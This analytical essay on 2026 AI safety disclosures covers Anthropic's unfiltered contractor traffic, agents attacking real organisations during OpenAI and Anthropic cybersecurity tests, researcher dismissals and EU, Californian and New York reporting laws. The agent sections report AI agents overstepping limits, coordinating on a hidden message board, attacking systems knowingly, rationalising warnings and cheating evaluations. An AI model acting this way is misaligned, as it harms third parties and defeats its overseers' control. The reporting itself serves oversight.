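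Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. A security practitioner's blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), explains that length matters because meaningful help with a biological weapon would take repeated interaction over weeks. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (thezvi) agrees that long-term use is probably more dangerous, but argues that an attacker may be stuck on only one or two steps, and a single conversation could then help a great deal. The review is weakest for this kind of misuse.

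The red-teaming transcripts are another weak point. Anthropic identified a red-teaming job as a way for an attacker to gain access, yet its staff read only 30 of these transcripts. If the 30 came from the 378 that Sonnet 5 had flagged, and ten of the 378 were real attempts to get help with a weapon, there was a 43% chance that staff read none of the ten. Staff might not have recognised a real attempt anyway, because a red-teamer's job is to ask the questions an attacker would ask. To tell attackers from red-teamers, Anthropic would need to compare the transcripts with what each person had been assigned to test.

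Reading flagged transcripts also shows only how often Sonnet 5 raised false alarms. To estimate how much it missed, Anthropic could insert known harmful conversations into the data and count how many the model flagged. Staff could also read a random sample of the transcripts it passed as safe, although real misuse would probably be too rare to appear in a small sample.

### The corrected risk rating

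In February 2026, with the gap still open, Anthropic rated the risk from non-novel chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". It said its protections included real-time classifiers and manual vetting of users exempt from them. That may have been accurate for customers, but about 50,000 contractors were also exempt, and Anthropic had not vetted them. Anthropic now acknowledges that the February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and it has changed its rating for that period to "low".

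Anthropic made this change without finding evidence of harm. It reasoned that the discovery pointed to an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". This is sensible because a company that missed such a large gap for eleven months should be less sure that it has found the rest. thezvi agrees that this is the right worry, and adds that someone who claims to have got past the classifiers may well have found a route where they don't run, rather than a jailbreak.

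The size of this change is hard to judge because "very low", "low" and "medium" seem to have no strict definitions. The rating also couldn't have alerted a reader in February to the problem. A more useful report would list every channel through which people can reach a model, the safeguards that run on each, and the date those safeguards were last tested. Making that list might have led Anthropic to the contractor platforms.

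### Four months from discovery to publication

Anthropic can't be blamed for not disclosing in February a gap it hadn't yet discovered. The delay after April is harder to justify. The table applies deadlines from other fields, treating 30 April, the latest possible date, as the day Anthropic found and fixed the gap. None of these deadlines legally covers AI classifiers.

| Practice | Deadline | Latest date | Who would hear |
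|---|---|---|---|
| US vehicle defects | Five working days after determining that a safety defect exists | 7 May | The regulator |
| Project Zero | 30 days after a fix | 30 May | The public |
| CERT/CC | 45 days after first trying to contact the vendor | 14 June | The public |
| Anthropic's risk report | The next periodic report | 14 August | The public |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, requires each risk report to cover events up to a date no more than 30 days before publication. Reports can be six months apart, so a weakness Anthropic finds just after that date could go unreported for about seven months. Anthropic can add late discoveries, and in August it included a training-data error it had found after the report's 15 July cut-off.

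The policy also requires separate updates between reports, but only when a new model is significantly more capable or poses significantly greater risks than the models Anthropic has already analysed. Discovering that a safeguard had not been running doesn't trigger one. Anthropic should probably add that trigger, because a broken safeguard can make a model more dangerous by as much as a new ability can.

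One important advantage of disclosing failures in periodic reports is that nobody has to decide whether a problem deserves its own announcement, the decision General Motors kept postponing. The policy requires each report to discuss noteworthy cases in which Anthropic's protections departed, even temporarily, from what the previous report described. This makes it harder for a company to omit an embarrassing failure that it has already fixed.

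But important news can get lost in a 186-page report. The Next Web considered the contractor gap the most serious thing in it, while most of the press led with a change in the rating for misalignment, the risk that models act on harmful aims of their own.

Anthropic sometimes tells people about its classifiers before a risk report comes out. When it narrowed the biology classifier on Claude Fable 5 to block fewer harmless requests, it explained the change in a separate post. It could have announced the contractor gap the same way. Its threat intelligence reports, like its risk reports, are periodic, but Anthropic (2026) describes telling authorities and other companies, where appropriate, about misuse it has disrupted, and publishing case studies later.

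### Who could have heard earlier

Neither The Next Web nor ai.rud.is mentions a regulator, outside evaluator or board learning of the contractor gap before August. Anthropic may still have told someone, since private warnings are often never made public.

Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to help keep the company to its public-interest mission, had a particular claim to early notice. On 29 April 2026, Anthropic changed its policy to require regular briefings for the Trust. The July version of the policy also requires Anthropic to notify the board promptly if a staff member reports a breach of the policy and Anthropic confirms both the breach and a material safety risk. But that rule may not cover a failure that nobody reports as a breach. A better rule would require prompt notice whenever a safeguard against catastrophic harm has been off by mistake, regardless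 of who found the problem or how they classified it.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, was also reviewing the February report when Anthropic found the gap. It shared a draft review with Anthropic on 14 April and two finished versions on 27 April. METR did not review the chapters on weapons, but it expected Anthropic to revise the report in response to its comments on another chapter. That revision would have been a natural place to correct the account of the classifiers too.

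### Would a notice in April have helped attackers?

Anthropic had to close the gap before announcing it, or it would have told about 50,000 people that nothing was filtering their questions. But once the classifiers were running, the contractors couldn't use the information to get unfiltered access again. A short notice might have read as follows:

"From May 2025 to April 2026, our classifiers against biological weapons did not run on traffic from human-feedback contractors. We have fixed this and are reviewing the transcripts. Our February risk report did not take this gap into account."

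The main danger is that an attacker might look for a contractor job at another company with the same gap. Anthropic could have reduced this danger by warning other developers privately and giving them 30 days to check their systems. This would have been an example of telling different groups different things at different times. Waiting until August reduced the danger only if other developers had checked their systems by then. Anthropic says it discloses such failures partly so that other developers will look for the same gaps, which is a good reason to tell them as soon as possible.

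A better reason for a short delay was that a public notice could have prompted any contractor who had misused a model to destroy evidence before Anthropic finished its review. Anthropic might also have wanted to publish the results of the review along with the bad news. But it could have set a date, such as 30 May, and published the short notice then unless the police or another outside body asked it to wait. It could have added the results when they were ready.

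### What Anthropic leaves out

Under the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic may redact parts of a risk report to comply with the law or to protect intellectual property, public safety or privacy. It may also redact text for other reasons. It must disclose that each redaction exists and aim to give a brief reason.

For its pilot report, Anthropic (2025) redacted commercially sensitive text only if the public benefit of publishing it didn't justify disclosure. The newer list sets no such condition for intellectual property, though Anthropic has promised to keep redactions to a minimum. An outside reviewer would also have to judge whether the redactions are reasonably balanced against the public's interest in transparency.

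In the August report, Anthropic lists ten measures that protect its models from theft and redacts caveats about six of them, without revealing which six. Readers can therefore tell that the protections are weaker than the list suggests, but a thief doesn't learn which ones to attack. Anthropic also withheld specific weaknesses in its internal monitoring to keep them out of search engines and training data. ai.rud.is considered this reasonable but still a notable loss of transparency.

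Other redactions are harder to judge. The contents page of the February report lists one appendix only as "[Appendix redacted]", without giving its topic. In August, Anthropic left out an incident that Claude, in a review of the draft, had rated among the most informative about whether the company's models were aligned.

Anthropic gave Claude access to internal messages, documents and code, and published Claude's criticisms. Claude concluded that Anthropic could have included a more abstract account of the incident, and that "the public record is poorer for its absence". Claude is hardly independent of Anthropic and spent only 24 minutes on the review. But Anthropic called the criticisms fair, and readers can at least learn from the review that something important is missing. A person outside the company should decide whether a shorter account would be safe to publish.

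But that decision might not go to an outsider. The policy requires a full external review only if the report covers a model that has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research and the public version is "significantly redacted", meaning it omits so much that a reader couldn't meaningfully judge the conclusions. The Trust has been able to request a review in other cases since April, but did not request one for the August report. thezvi would have requested one for at least the next report.

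### METR's reviews

METR has already shown how an outsider can check redactions. For the 2025 pilot, Anthropic gave METR all the redacted text and asked whether the redactions were appropriate. In a later report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic again promised to show some outside reviewers the redacted text and ask them the same question. METR read a version that included five passages missing from the public one, and got answers to more than two dozen questions. An outsider with this access can tell readers whether the hidden text changes the conclusion without revealing it.

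In May 2026, METR (2026) published two versions of a review of one chapter in Anthropic's February risk report. The chapter covered the danger that AI could automate research. One version reviewed the chapter as METR had received it, and the other allowed for corrections METR expected. This time METR had no specific redactions to judge. The chapter still relied heavily on private evidence, and METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have published that evidence.

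METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but found that Anthropic's evidence did not establish this. The evidence came mainly from a survey of 16 employees about whether Opus 4.6 could soon replace an entry-level researcher. The lowest probability they could choose was "<50%", so the risk could have been substantial even if all 16 had chosen it. METR agreed with the conclusion partly because of its own tests and because the model had been in public use for months without credible reports of such automation.

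METR also found an error that no public reader could have caught. Anthropic had written that none of the 16 employees believed the model met the threshold, but METR learned through private correspondence that one of them had never directly answered the question. The error is minor compared with the contractor gap, but it shows why a reviewer needs to see the evidence behind a report.

A reviewer with access to Anthropic's documents would probably still have missed the contractor gap, because the documents were wrong about where the classifiers ran. The reviewer would have needed to test the systems directly. In February and March 2026, a METR staff member tested Anthropic's internal monitoring this way and found several new weaknesses in three weeks, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. A similar test of the biological classifiers, covering every route to the models, might well have found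 the gap before April.

METR's independence also had limits. Anthropic could veto publication of the review of the February report. METR was free to reveal that it was working on a review, however, so a veto would have been hard to hide. METR wants to limit Anthropic's future control to redacting sensitive information. The review took about nine weeks from its official start to publication, so if a failure were still putting people at risk, Anthropic would have to publish first and let the reviewer comment later.

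### Praise and criticism

thezvi was sceptical of the risk reports at first but came to value them. Anthropic had chosen to reveal several embarrassing failures, and thezvi had expected mistakes at least as bad. The favourable verdict depends on the published failures being representative of the rest, which an outsider can't check. thezvi was also troubled that errors like the contractor gap could last so long and affect so many people.

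ai.rud.is was less forgiving about the contractor gap, concluding that an eleven-month failure that also disabled its own logging was not minor, whatever its outcome. That seems right. Anthropic found no misuse, but it had no working control that would have prevented or recorded it. ai.rud.is still considered the accounts of incidents the most useful part of the report, because they make specific claims that someone could prove wrong.

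The Next Web pointed out that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Customers might therefore conclude that Anthropic's are the least reliable, although other companies may have looked less carefully for failures or kept quiet about them. A company could no longer look safer by saying nothing if every developer had to state, twice a year, which safeguards had failed to run, on what traffic and for how long.

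## OpenAI and Anthropic agents that broke out of tests

Anthropic found no clear misuse from the eleven months when its biological classifiers were off for contractors. But in July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their agents had attacked real organisations during tests for which the companies had deliberately turned off some safeguards. An agent seems more likely to go beyond its limits if it works alone for hours or days, lacks some of its usual safeguards and can't find a legitimate way to finish its task. These conditions matter outside tests too, because many businesses now run agents.

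The attacks happened during cybersecurity evaluations, which test how dangerous a model is by having it try to break into a practice target. Testers turn off the classifiers to measure the model rather than its filters. They normally rely on a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, to contain the agent.

### OpenAI's post on long-running models

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes staff's trial of a new model that could work alone for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they reached the limits of their sandbox, but the new one often kept trying. In one case it posted its results on a public website, despite instructions to post them only in an internal channel.

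OpenAI paused access to the model, then restored limited access after adding a monitor that follows the whole course of an agent's work, because a series of steps can be harmful even if each one looks acceptable. It also found that its models were worse at retaining instructions during long runs, which anyone who instructs an agent at the start and leaves it running overnight would want to know. Training could improve this.

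The post is fairly specific about the circumstance and the safeguards that failed, but it doesn't name the model, date the pause or give any failure rates. OpenAI had restored access "several weeks" earlier, so it had probably known about the problem since at least June. The delay exposed few customers to this model because only OpenAI's staff could use it.

On the day the post came out, OpenAI established that other OpenAI agents had broken into another company. In the post, OpenAI said it had seen no serious circumvention of safeguards since it restored access. This may have been true of that one model, and the post's writers may not have known about the attack, but a reader would have thought the problem was much closer to being solved than it was.

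### What OpenAI knew before the Hugging Face attack

The other company was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The 27 June entry comes from OpenAI's longer technical report, which Sabin (2026) summarised for Axios in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

| Date in 2026 | What happened inside OpenAI | What the public heard |
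|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team notices an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Nothing |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to agents using the message board and let the test continue | Nothing |
| 4–5 July | Agent activity causes an outage, and OpenAI opens a security incident. Tests resume within days | Nothing |
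| 8–13 July | Agents communicate again and attack Hugging Face | Nothing |
| 16 July | OpenAI doesn't yet know that its agents were responsible | Hugging Face announces an unusually automated cyberattack |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to stop the tests and connect them with the attack | The post on long-running models, which doesn't mention the attack |
| 21 July | The investigation continues | OpenAI admits that its models were responsible |
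| 5 August | The investigation continues | OpenAI presents a chronology at Black Hat, a security conference |
| 26 August | OpenAI finishes its technical report | The report, and an investigation by people from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation |

OpenAI told Hugging Face and the public about its agents' attack on Hugging Face within about a day of learning of it. OpenAI's conduct in the eight weeks before that is harder to defend. It says the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the message board or understand its significance, yet staff had traced an alert to the board only eight days earlier. As at General Motors, different people in the company held different parts of the evidence.

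OpenAI's two accounts of these weeks, published on the same day, also differ slightly. In the technical report, OpenAI wrote that some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response. In the blog post, it wrote more frankly that they "should have". However, the post's timeline leaves out the alert of 27 June, which is some of the evidence for that judgement.

OpenAI had monitors reading its models' written reasoning in many training runs and most internal coding agents, but not in these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems. An anonymous employee had already revealed in July that evaluations ran on a system without monitoring by default, according to Booth's *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (TIME, 2026).

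Hugging Face gave the first public warning five days after the agents broke into its systems, before it knew who was responsible. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI discovered its connection to the break-in when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learned that they had already been cancelled.

### From confused agents to agents that knew better

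In an early explanation, OpenAI said the models had acted only "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem", Fortune (2026) reported on 29 July. The article added that the models might not have thought of their actions as cheating.

The August reports were more worrying. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents took part in the attack. The agents realised that they were exceeding their task and that the attack was unethical. Some refused to take part, but most of those that came across the attack at its height joined in.

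The agents were still trying to pass the test. But OpenAI found that most of them had already obtained the right answers by cheating, and continued because they wrongly assumed the scoring system would check how they had done it. The attack did not improve their scores. OpenAI also found that it had rewarded some similar cheating during training. The August accounts show that customers can't safely assume an agent will stop once it has identified where the limits are, as the July accounts alone might have suggested.

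### Anthropic's retreat from its first explanation

OpenAI's admission prompted Anthropic to search the records of its cybersecurity tests. Anthropic found three incidents within about a day and described them in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). An outside company, Irregular, had built the tests. According to the prompts, Claude had no internet access, but it did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

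| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic knew | What the public heard |
|---|---|---|
| January to July | Four incidents take place, and Anthropic doesn't notice them | Nothing |
| 23–24 July | It stops its cybersecurity tests and identifies three incidents | Nothing |
| 27 July | It notifies Irregular and starts contacting the three affected organisations | Nothing |
| 30 July | It has reviewed 141,006 test runs | Anthropic reports the three incidents and mainly blames the test setup |
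| 4 August | It is still investigating | The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports harmful actions in its own tests, mostly by Claude Mythos 5 |
| August | It finds records that its first review had missed | |
| 31 August | Its preliminary analysis points to two faults in the models' behaviour | Anthropic blames both its security and the models |
| September | It has searched 481 million records | Anthropic reports a fourth incident, from January, and withdraws part of its July explanation |

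In July, Anthropic described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools.) Claude had been told that everything was simulated, so it treated the real systems it found as part of the exercise.

Some facts in the same post did not fit this explanation well. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company and carried on. Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing malicious software on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but then convinced itself that it was in a simulation and published the software, which 15 real systems installed. Only the third model, which was unreleased, stopped when it realised that its target was real. Anthropic saw this as a reason for "cautious optimism" because that model was the newest.

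AISI's *Incident Report* weakens the explanation further. It describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge. In ten of them, agents took harmful actions against real people or organisations. In the worst case, an agent invented several identities and tried to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code, but the volunteer refused. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so a false statement that they had none can't explain what they did.

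By 31 August, Anthropic blamed motivated reasoning and recklessness as well as its own security, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It gave the evidence in a long assessment in September. Anthropic had rerun Mythos 5 from various points in the incident with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Copies given the same evidence without the earlier context were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. This suggests that motivation to finish the task had distorted how the model interpreted the evidence.

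The most hopeful finding from July was that the unreleased model had decided to stop its attack. When Anthropic reran the model in the September experiments, the model continued the attack in most cases, so its earlier decision may have been luck. A simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident gave better evidence of progress. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. But the newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so it's hard to know what they would do in a real one.

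Anthropic admitted that in July it had relied too heavily on Claude's own account of its beliefs, which was a useful correction. The misconfigured tests still mattered, since none of these attacks would have happened without internet access. Customers could have ignored a mistake in someone else's test, but they needed to know about the incidents once the explanation included the model's tendency to explain away warning signs, because that tendency comes with the model they use.

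Publishing quickly doesn't excuse the explanation Anthropic gave in July. AISI also published within a week of discovering its incident, but it left open the question of when the agents had understood that their actions were real. Anthropic could have published the same facts on 30 July and said it didn't yet know why the models had acted as they did.

### What customers and victims needed to know

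The organisations that the agents attacked needed to hear first, so they could change their passwords and check for damage. Neither of the two that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had noticed the intrusion. In the most serious incident, which involved Opus 4.7, Claude obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of a company's data. The earliest of the three incidents dated from April, and the victim of the January attack must have waited about seven months. Anthropic had been reviewing only a sample of such tests after the fact, and could have discovered the attacks and told the victims sooner with a more thorough review.

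The customers most at risk were the organisations with direct access to Mythos 5, the model that behaved worst. It runs without the cybersecurity safeguards that would have stopped that behaviour. On 31 August, a month after the first report, Anthropic was still developing advice for these customers. It may have warned them privately in the meantime. If it did not, it should have, because a list of basic precautions would have taken a day to write.

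Most customers had more protection. Anthropic found that the cybersecurity classifiers on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three main incidents. The classifiers in Claude Code's auto mode, which is meant to block agents' dangerous actions, would have blocked only two. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's usual instructions and harness could reduce its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold, but a business that builds its own agent may lack them. OpenAI's post doesn't give the starting rate. If 10% of runs went wrong without these protections, one in every 1,000 would still go wrong after a hundredfold reduction.

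The rate also depends heavily on circumstances. In AISI's tests, agents using Mythos 5 took harmful actions in nine of 43 runs, or 21%. In Anthropic's July review, Claude attacked real systems in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. AISI's agents all had internet access, and in some runs a faulty prompt led them to believe no legitimate solution existed. They could also reuse what earlier agents had left behind, so the nine runs weren't independent. Most of Anthropic's runs presumably offered far less opportunity to do harm.

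Tasks that an agent can't complete seem to be an important part of the condition. OpenAI's test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of its models had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Anthropic's agents also looked elsewhere when they couldn't reach their intended targets. Impossible tasks aren't the whole explanation, because some of AISI's agents misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed. But ordinary businesses often give agents impossible tasks, for example by asking them to fix a program without access to the broken part.

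A short notice to customers could have read:

An agent that can't finish its task may look for ways around its limits, especially during long runs. The people running it can help prevent this by telling it which systems it may use and that it may stop and report failure. They can also restrict its internet access and have a monitor or a person check the whole run.

OpenAI knew enough to publish most of this notice by 20 July. The notice doesn't reveal how any agent got past a control, so OpenAI did not need to wait for repairs. On 31 August, Anthropic gave outside testers similar advice, which included phrasing a limit as an instruction ("You should not access the internet") instead of a statement about the environment. Anthropic specified that the practices did not apply to customers using models with safeguards, but those customers could quickly adopt the instruction phrasing too.

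OpenAI's September notice about the missing monitor in the Chat Completions API was more useful to deployers than most of what either company had published about the incidents.

### What outside investigators were allowed to examine

OpenAI let Wijk and colleagues, who took no payment, work in its offices for six days and question staff, and it gave them about 1,300 records of agents' work. They could not test the main model involved, and they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also taken part in the attack, to read the records.

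OpenAI also chose the period the outsiders would examine, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all their data came from the last week of it. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of its own investigation, and how the behaviour had arisen in training. The outsiders could therefore establish what the agents had done but not when OpenAI should have noticed. The public has only OpenAI's account of the missed signals in May and June.

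OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report except the general terms of their work. The investigators stated at the top that they had pointed out every removal important to their conclusions. One removal they pointed out concerned how the main model had been trained and used. The Decoder reported that METR wants future investigators to be able to search training data for similar incidents. This would help with the question OpenAI excluded.

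Anthropic's later agreement with METR is broader. It runs for eight weeks, can be extended, and covers records from outside the period of the incidents. While collecting material for METR, Anthropic discovered the records that its July review had missed. Anthropic also plans to publish regular findings on its models' behaviour, with set criteria for what to report and when. Its alignment researchers now list a further report on unintended actions in Anthropic's tests and internal use.

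### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

Outside investigators also depend on employees who know where to look. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, raised doubts about how freely its staff could talk to investigators. News of the dismissals broke on 1 October, and the three published an open letter a week later, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). OpenAI responded with an internal memo and a public statement, Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.

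OpenAI and the researchers it fired disagree about the reason. OpenAI said that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. Korbak said the reason given was how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI systems monitorable, and had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes that OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. Chan (2026) reports these accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* and notes that OpenAI did not give more specific reasons.

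Outsiders can't settle this without knowing what the researchers shared and what the policies said. Both sides could be partly right, since someone can share safety information for good reasons and still break a rule about how to share it. A company also has legitimate reasons to control details that could help an attacker or a competitor.

The effect of the dismissals on other employees may matter more than who was right. The three wrote that communications about their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak. If so, the next investigators may learn less than Wijk and colleagues, who interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth and found many of them forthcoming. Employees who don't know exactly what they may disclose will probably disclose much less than they're allowed to.

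Anthropic's agreement with METR offers a partial solution because it explicitly permits employees to share confidential information with the investigators. OpenAI could make a similar agreement and name someone who can quickly approve disclosures it doesn't cover. One of the oversight groups that received the researchers' letter could also review the evidence and publish its conclusion about the dismissals without revealing the confidential material.

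## What European, Californian and New York law requires developers to report

OpenAI and Anthropic largely decided for themselves what to tell the public about their agents' attacks. Laws in the EU and California now limit that freedom, and a New York law will do the same from 1 January 2027. But most of the reporting duties arise when a developer releases a new model or a serious incident occurs. A developer that discovers a weak safeguard between releases, before tracing any harm to it, may have to tell only the businesses that build on its model, and only in the EU.

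### What each law demands

The EU's AI Act came into force in 2024 and applies in stages. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. New York's law is the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The table also includes the EU's Code of Practice, which developers can follow voluntarily to show that they comply with parts of the AI Act.

| Rule | What the developer discloses | To whom | When | What can stay secret |
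|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | Instructions for a high-risk system, including circumstances that create risk | Businesses that use the system | With the system, from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | The article lists no exceptions |
| AI Act, Article 53 | A model's capabilities and limitations | Businesses that build on the model | No fixed deadline, but the information must stay up to date | Trade secrets and other confidential business information |
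| AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incidents involving the most capable models | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay", or 2 to 15 days under the Code | Authorities must keep the report confidential |
| Code of Practice | A report on a model's risks and protections | The AI Office | Before release | The public has no automatic access to the full report |
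| SB 53 | A transparency report | The public | By the release of a new or substantially modified model | Trade secrets, security details and some other matter, with an explanation |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if death or serious injury is imminent | The public can't obtain the report through a records request |
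| SB 53 | Summaries of catastrophic risk from the developer's own use of its models | The same office | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | As for incidents |
| RAISE Act | The same three kinds of report | The public, or a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services | As in California, but 72 hours for most incidents | As in California |

### Instructions for high-risk systems

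Article 13 of the AI Act is the closest of these rules to a US drug label. The current text, which the European Commission publishes as *Article 13*, requires the maker of a high-risk system to supply instructions that state "any known or foreseeable circumstance", in intended use or reasonably foreseeable misuse, that may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. The instructions must also state how accurate the system was in tests and what could change that. If a company knew that its tool for screening job applicants did worse on long CVs, it would have to tell the employers who used it.

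The main rules for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Cooley, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them when it came into force on 27 July (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, Official Journal of the European Union, 2026). The instructions now become compulsory on 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, according to *Article 13* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, an unofficial site that tracks the Act.

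Even then, Article 13 won't cover most chatbot conversations. Whether a system is high-risk depends on what it is for, so a general chatbot doesn't qualify just because some of its users are vulnerable.

### What deployers must learn about a model

Article 53 of the EU AI Act covers general-purpose models, including the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. Developers must give businesses that build on a model enough information to have "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of it, and must keep that information up to date. These rules have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Developers of open-source models are exempt unless the model poses a "systemic risk", the Act's term for a large-scale danger specific to the most capable models.

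It's less clear what counts as a limitation. The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the minimum content, such as the model's intended tasks, its release date and its number of parameters. Nothing on the list concerns safeguards. For example, a developer must state the maximum size of the model's input, but not how well the safeguards work as a conversation approaches that size.

The list is only a minimum, so Article 53 may require more. A decline in the effect of safety training over a long conversation is a property of the model, and a business could hardly have a good understanding of the model without knowing about it. A missing monitor is a harder case, because a developer could argue that the monitor belongs to its product rather than to the model. Article 53 might not have required OpenAI to publish its notice about the Chat Completions API.

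### Serious incidents in the EU

Developers of models with systemic risk must also report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* gives the deadline only as "without undue delay". The law firm Latham & Watkins lists the outcomes that make an incident serious:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
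- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), sets more exact deadlines. A developer has two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure that its model caused or probably caused, according to the Dutch responsible-AI organisation ALLAI (2025). It has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, according to the law firm BCLP. The longest deadline is 15 days. The developer must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI.

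act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that an incident report should eventually cover any safeguards that failed or that someone bypassed, along with related patterns the developer has noticed, such as near misses. These details would be very useful to a regulator. But the developer has to provide them only after a serious incident, too late for the near misses to serve as a warning, and can leave them out of the first report.

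The Commission published a form for these reports in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. A standard form should make it easier to compare incidents at different companies, which is nearly impossible with system cards.

The Code also requires developers to prepare a Safety and Security Model Report before releasing a model, describing the risks they assessed and the protections they chose. They must update the report if later evidence seriously undermines the case that the risks are acceptable.

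### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The European Commission could not enforce the rules on general-purpose models during their first year, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand a developer's documents and any other information it needs to check compliance. A developer can be fined for an incomplete or misleading answer under the European Commission's *Article 91*. The Commission can also evaluate the models directly, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92*.

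The power to test models matters because a developer's documents can be wrong, as Anthropic's February risk report was about its classifiers.

*Article 93* of the EU AI Act also lets the European Commission ask a developer to reduce a serious risk, restrict a model or withdraw it. The article doesn't mention public warnings, but the Commission can ask for measures to comply with Article 53, which could include telling deployers about a limitation the developer had left out.

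### California's SB 53

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The law adds duties for developers whose annual revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million.

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The basic report covers only simple facts, such as the model's languages, intended uses and general restrictions. Large developers must also summarize which catastrophic risks they assessed, what they found, and how far outside evaluators took part. They can put all this in a system card.

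A risk counts as "catastrophic" here only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute in a specified way, such as by giving expert help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. A developer can therefore comply without publishing anything about how its chatbot responds to suicidal users.

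The definition of a "critical safety incident" is just as narrow. It covers four situations:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk results in actual harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Behaviour in an evaluation designed to provoke such deception doesn't count.

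OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without causing any known death or injury. OpenAI might still have had to report the break-in under the fourth heading, because the agents communicated through an improvised message board and went beyond their limits. But someone would have to show that the agents had deceived OpenAI and that the danger of a catastrophe had increased. The exception for evaluations wouldn't necessarily apply, because the test was designed to measure hacking.

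SB 53 also forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. An exception for statements made reasonably and in good faith would probably protect Anthropic's February description of its classifiers, since Anthropic hadn't yet found the gap. It is harder to say what Anthropic had to tell its readers after April, because the law doesn't expressly require a developer to correct a statement that it later finds to be wrong.

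Large developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and they break the law if they don't follow their own framework. If a developer promised in its framework to disclose failed safeguards within 30 days, that promise would therefore be enforceable. This gives company lawyers a reason to keep promises vague. A developer can weaken its framework later, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

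### What developers can redact

A developer can redact the documents it publishes under SB 53 where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without defeating the purpose of the redaction. It must also keep the unredacted text for five years.

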